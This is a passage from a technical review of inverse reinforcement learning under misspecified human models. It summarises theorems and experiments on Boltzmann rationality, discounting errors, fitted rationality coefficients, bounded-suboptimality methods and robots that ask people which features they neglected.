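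In a more natural case, a simulated driver was trying to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The observer knew how many steps ahead the driver planned and had to work out which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer typically gave the true weight a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough, and the typical probability rose to 50%. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would give the robot a known bias to work with, but they didn't test this.

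### How a small error becomes a large one

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the wrong models were often very wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied models that are nearly right in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure a model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to the model's probability, averaged over the person's actual actions. For example, a model that gives a fair coin a 58% chance of heads has a divergence of 0.013.

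Their first theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, and an observer who picks the reward that makes the data most probable. For any such task, any assumed model and any data set, there is a demonstrator who differs from the model by as little as you like, yet leads the observer to a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

In a rough version of one of their examples, with numbers filled in, someone sets a dial between 0 and 1. Their taste is a number θ, also between 0 and 1, and people with a higher θ prefer higher settings. The observer sees a single setting, 0.9, assumes Boltzmann rationality and concludes that θ is close to 1. But if this person's θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann model predicts to choose a setting within a band around 0.9 that is a trillionth of the dial wide. Under the correct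 model, the setting is overwhelming evidence that θ is almost 0. The Boltzmann model's error is still only about 0.013, because the band is so narrow that even someone with such a low θ would land in it less than once in 1,000 tries.

Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. The quirk has to occur at exactly the actions in the data set, and the data set isn't typical of what the person does, even though it contains their single most likely setting.

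Their second theorem excludes quirks of this kind. If θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̃ the observer's estimate, then

average of (θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c) × model error

Here the model error is the KL divergence under the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The condition is that each action's log probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c, so an action that has become less likely as θ rises can't become more likely again. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding.

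They mention a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. Beth, the sophisticated hyperbolic discounter on her way to the café, also violates it. She takes the short route if she cares very little or a great deal about the café, and the detour if she cares a moderate amount. The probability that she takes the short route therefore falls and then rises as the café becomes more valuable to her, so the theorem does not apply to her.

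Even where the condition holds, the guarantee can be weak. For example, suppose a Boltzmann person with β = 1 can accept or decline a prize worth θ. If θ is between 0 and 2, c is 0.105, and a model error of 0.02 allows a typical error of about 0.6 in θ. If θ can be as high as 5, c falls to 0.0066, and the same model error allows an error of about 2.5. The person accepts a prize worth 4 almost as reliably as one worth 5, so a small change in the acceptance rate changes the estimate of θ a lot.

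Hong and colleagues' experiments gave more encouraging results than these numbers. In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal of unknown value. The person was either overconfident about their moves or short-sighted, but the observer assumed they were Boltzmann-rational. As the bias grew stronger, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the model error. The same happened in Lunar Lander, where the observer inferred the landing pad's position from pilots who misjudged their thrusters or were still learning to fly.

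To test with real human errors, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained an imitation policy on the combined recordings. Like Reddy and colleagues' players, these people tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The researchers treated the imitation policy as the demonstrator. They started with a near-optimal model of the demonstrator, and as they mixed in more of the imitation policy, the estimate of the pad's position improved steadily.

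This is good evidence against sudden failures between that model and the correct one. But the reward was a single number, and every intermediate model was a mixture that included part of the correct model. A psychologist's next theory of human piloting might instead be better in some situations and worse in others. Hong and colleagues also assume that the correct model would identify the reward uniquely. Skalse and Abate's later work on hyperbolic discounters shows that this assumption can fail.

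A small error in the reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between rewards because a small disagreement can always lead to a large loss in some new environment. If a machine infers that an action has a reward of 0.01 when the true reward is −0.01, taking the action once does little harm, but the machine may repeat it a million times.

### Which errors do no harm

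Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the observer has unlimited data but a wrong model of the person, and work out exactly which errors in the model still allow an acceptable inferred reward. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

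The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard whatever pattern the person's errors follow, provided that in every state the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The smoker does not satisfy this condition, because their usual choice is a mistake.

A Boltzmann model with the wrong rationality coefficient still meets the stronger standard of ranking every option correctly, but other errors in the model can change the ranking. Suppose three roads are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a driver, who takes them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. An observer who assumes the driver is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 infers that the second road is worth 1.61 less than the first and the third only 0.22 less. The observer identifies the best road correctly, but would recommend the worst one if the best were closed.

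A model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any error, even by the weaker standard. None of the usual models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in trivial cases. Skalse and Abate found the result for discounting surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. They also showed that restricting the possible rewards usually doesn't help. One exception is when only one transition carries any reward, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is best.

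These theorems don't contradict Hong and colleagues' bound, because the theorems count an inferred reward as wrong if it changes the optimal policy at all. Skalse and Abate presume that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct policies, but leave the question to later work. Whether it would depends on what counts as nearly correct. Consider someone who chooses between 60 now and an income of 1 per step forever, starting now. With a discount factor of 0.98, the income is worth 50, so the person takes the 60. An observer who assumes 0.99, only 0.01 higher, multiplies the income by 100 instead of 50 and concludes that the person values it at less than 0.6 per step. Hong and colleagues' bound for a wrong discount factor also grows as the two factors get closer to 1, because it divides by each factor's distance from 1.

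### Whether the worst case matters

The more realistic danger is that the usual model of a person already has a large error, which can lead to a bad result even when the person's preferences are ordinary. Extreme cases, such as a person with a billionfold preference for a trillionth of a dial's range, are not a concern.

Hong and colleagues' bound is proportional to the human model's error under the true reward, which we can measure in tasks where the reward is known. When Laidlaw and Dragan gave a Boltzmann model the true reward of the cooking game, it predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing, so the bound gives little assurance there. In Banerjee and colleagues' simulation, standard IRL also failed to explain the behavior of a driver who overlooked ice. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that mistaking one type of bias for another does more harm than misjudging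 a bias's strength.

Hong and colleagues' bound depends on the model's error under the person's true reward, which can't be calculated in most applications because nobody knows that reward. A good fit to behaviour doesn't show that the error is small. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a person works through 99 boring days to reach a goal. A model that ignores distant goals can fit nearly all of this behaviour by inferring that the person likes boredom. Given the person's true reward, the same model would predict that they quit on the first day. Its error is therefore large, but only someone who already knew about the goal could calculate it.

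A rough correction can still help. In Steinhardt and Evans's example of Alice's delayed task, allowing for one kind of procrastination was enough to avoid concluding that she didn't care, even though nobody's procrastination follows a formula exactly. Chan and colleagues similarly found that a roughly correct model of the right bias does much better than a model of random error.

### Fitting one number

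The easiest improvement to the Boltzmann model is to estimate the rationality coefficient β instead of assuming it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tried this for three kinds of feedback. People could demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or say when a robot should have stopped. Each kind had its own β because some are easier than others.

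The tasks took place on grids of coloured squares. The researchers first ran a calibration phase with four known rewards and five pieces of feedback for each, and picked the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used five more pieces of feedback to infer an unknown reward, which set how much each colour was worth. They compared the result with those of two other observers, one that assumed β = 1 and one that had the correct model of the person.

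When the simulated person really was Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the default if the person was very noisy. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If someone picks an option worth 2 less than the alternative under the true reward, an observer who assumes that reward gives the choice a probability of 45% with β = 0.1, 12% with β = 1 and 0.005% with β = 5. A single slip would therefore convince an observer using β = 5 that the true reward was almost impossible. If the person never errs, an observer using a low β still ranks the true reward as highly as any other, but needs more data to become confident.

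This result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β is harmless, because the theorem assumes that the observer has unlimited data and that the rewards can grow or shrink to compensate for β. Ghosal and colleagues' observer had five pieces of feedback and a fixed range of possible rewards, so β determined how much it inferred from each one.

The value of β also determined which kind of feedback the robot should ask for. A demonstration is a choice among all possible routes, so a careful person's demonstration reveals a lot, but a very noisy person will probably take an uninformative route. A comparison offers only two routes, and the robot can pick a pair for which the answer would be informative. Comparisons were therefore more informative when β was low (a noisy person), and demonstrations were more informative when it was high.

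Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people systematic biases from Chan and colleagues' list, plus Boltzmann noise. Fitting β reduced the loss for short-sighted people and for those who judged an experience by its best moment, but made no difference for optimists. In many cases it still did much worse than knowing the bias. One reason was that the best β for an optimist depended on the reward, so a value fitted on the calibration tasks didn't suit the next task. For some strong optimists, the Boltzmann model didn't fit well under any reward.

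The results for extreme short-sightedness show that a model can pass the checks a researcher would make and still fail to identify the true reward. With a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour closely and β hardly varied from one reward to another, but nearly all the possible rewards fitted equally well.

The researchers also tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. For each reward, they fitted β on the other four and then inferred the fifth. This improved the inference from demonstrations but made no difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. Unlike in the studies of false beliefs, the researchers here measured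 how much real people erred in some tasks and used that to infer a reward in another. However, the sample was tiny, the tasks were all of one kind, and only the amount of error carried over. An observer can use a fitted β to decide how much less to trust a procrastinator's behaviour, but not to learn that the procrastinator values the work more than their delays suggest.

### Assuming less about mistakes

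*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula for mistakes with just an upper limit, ε, on how much reward each demonstrator loses by not acting optimally. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

Suppose two people choose between A and B, and let d be how much better A is for both of them. The first takes A 80% of the time and loses at most 0.5 on average compared with always choosing the better option. If A is better, this person loses 0.2d on average, so d is at most 2.5. If B is better, the average loss is 0.8 times the difference, so B is better by at most 0.625. The second person always takes A and loses at most 0.1, so B can't be better by more than 0.1. Together, the two limits put d between −0.1 and 2.5, whether the errors come from haste, ignorance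 or habit.

Adding demonstrators can only narrow the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the truly optimal behaviour can be close to optimal under the remaining rewards even if no demonstrator is good, provided that the demonstrators are competent at different things and the limits are tight enough. They illustrated this with a 20×20 grid containing 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew where one portal led and ignored the rest. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the best possible under the inferred reward, so 0 is perfect. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. With a standard Boltzmann-type method, it barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method treated the most common behaviour as evidence of what was good.

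In a second experiment, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the others. Kim and colleagues used the demonstrations to train a small language model to score answers. The model scored the correct answer above a slightly wrong one 64% of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75% when trained on all five. The standard method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

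The method still makes an assumption about rationality, but the assumption is a limit on how much a person loses by their choices rather than a formula. Suppose the smoker would be better off by 1 if they abstained. If we assume that they lose at most 0.1 by smoking, we exclude their true reward function. If we set the limit at 1, we keep the true one but also keep reward functions under which smoking is best. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, which requires an independent measure of performance. Their demonstrators also had different gaps in their knowledge, so one could make up for another, which wouldn't happen with people who all procrastinate.

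### Asking the person

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) examines a different source of error, which is that people don't attend to everything at once. In its example, someone guides a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

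Their model gives each feature of the task its own rationality coefficient:

P(route) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ)

φᵢ is the amount of feature i along the route, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. The route depends only on the product βᵢθᵢ, so zero attention looks the same as zero concern. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, compares the variation with simulations in which a demonstrator did or didn't attend to each feature, and names the one it is unsure about. It then asks for new demonstrations that take this feature into account. When it combines the two sets, it gives the laptop a low β in the old demonstrations and a high one in the new.

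Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers knew the true reward because they had told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. Each person gave new demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after the robot named the feature. On a scale where 1 covers the full range of possible rewards, the inferred behaviour improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and got worse by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions.

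Most of that advantage came from the change in β. Without it, the demonstrations that followed a named feature also made the result worse, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the same change to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The question did affect people's behavior, since they mostly reported concentrating on the named feature and their routes varied more in other ways. But its main use was to justify an assumption about their attention that the robot couldn't otherwise have made. People didn't find the task easier when the robot named the feature, and only five of the twelve preferred that condition.

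In the study with people, the robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it in advance. In simulation, the robot had to find the neglected features itself, and it generally learned the reward faster than one that asked about features at random. However, its test for neglected features depends on the person's errors being inconsistent. Someone who misjudges the length of the arm and always passes too close to the laptop would vary very little, so the test would not prompt the robot to ask.
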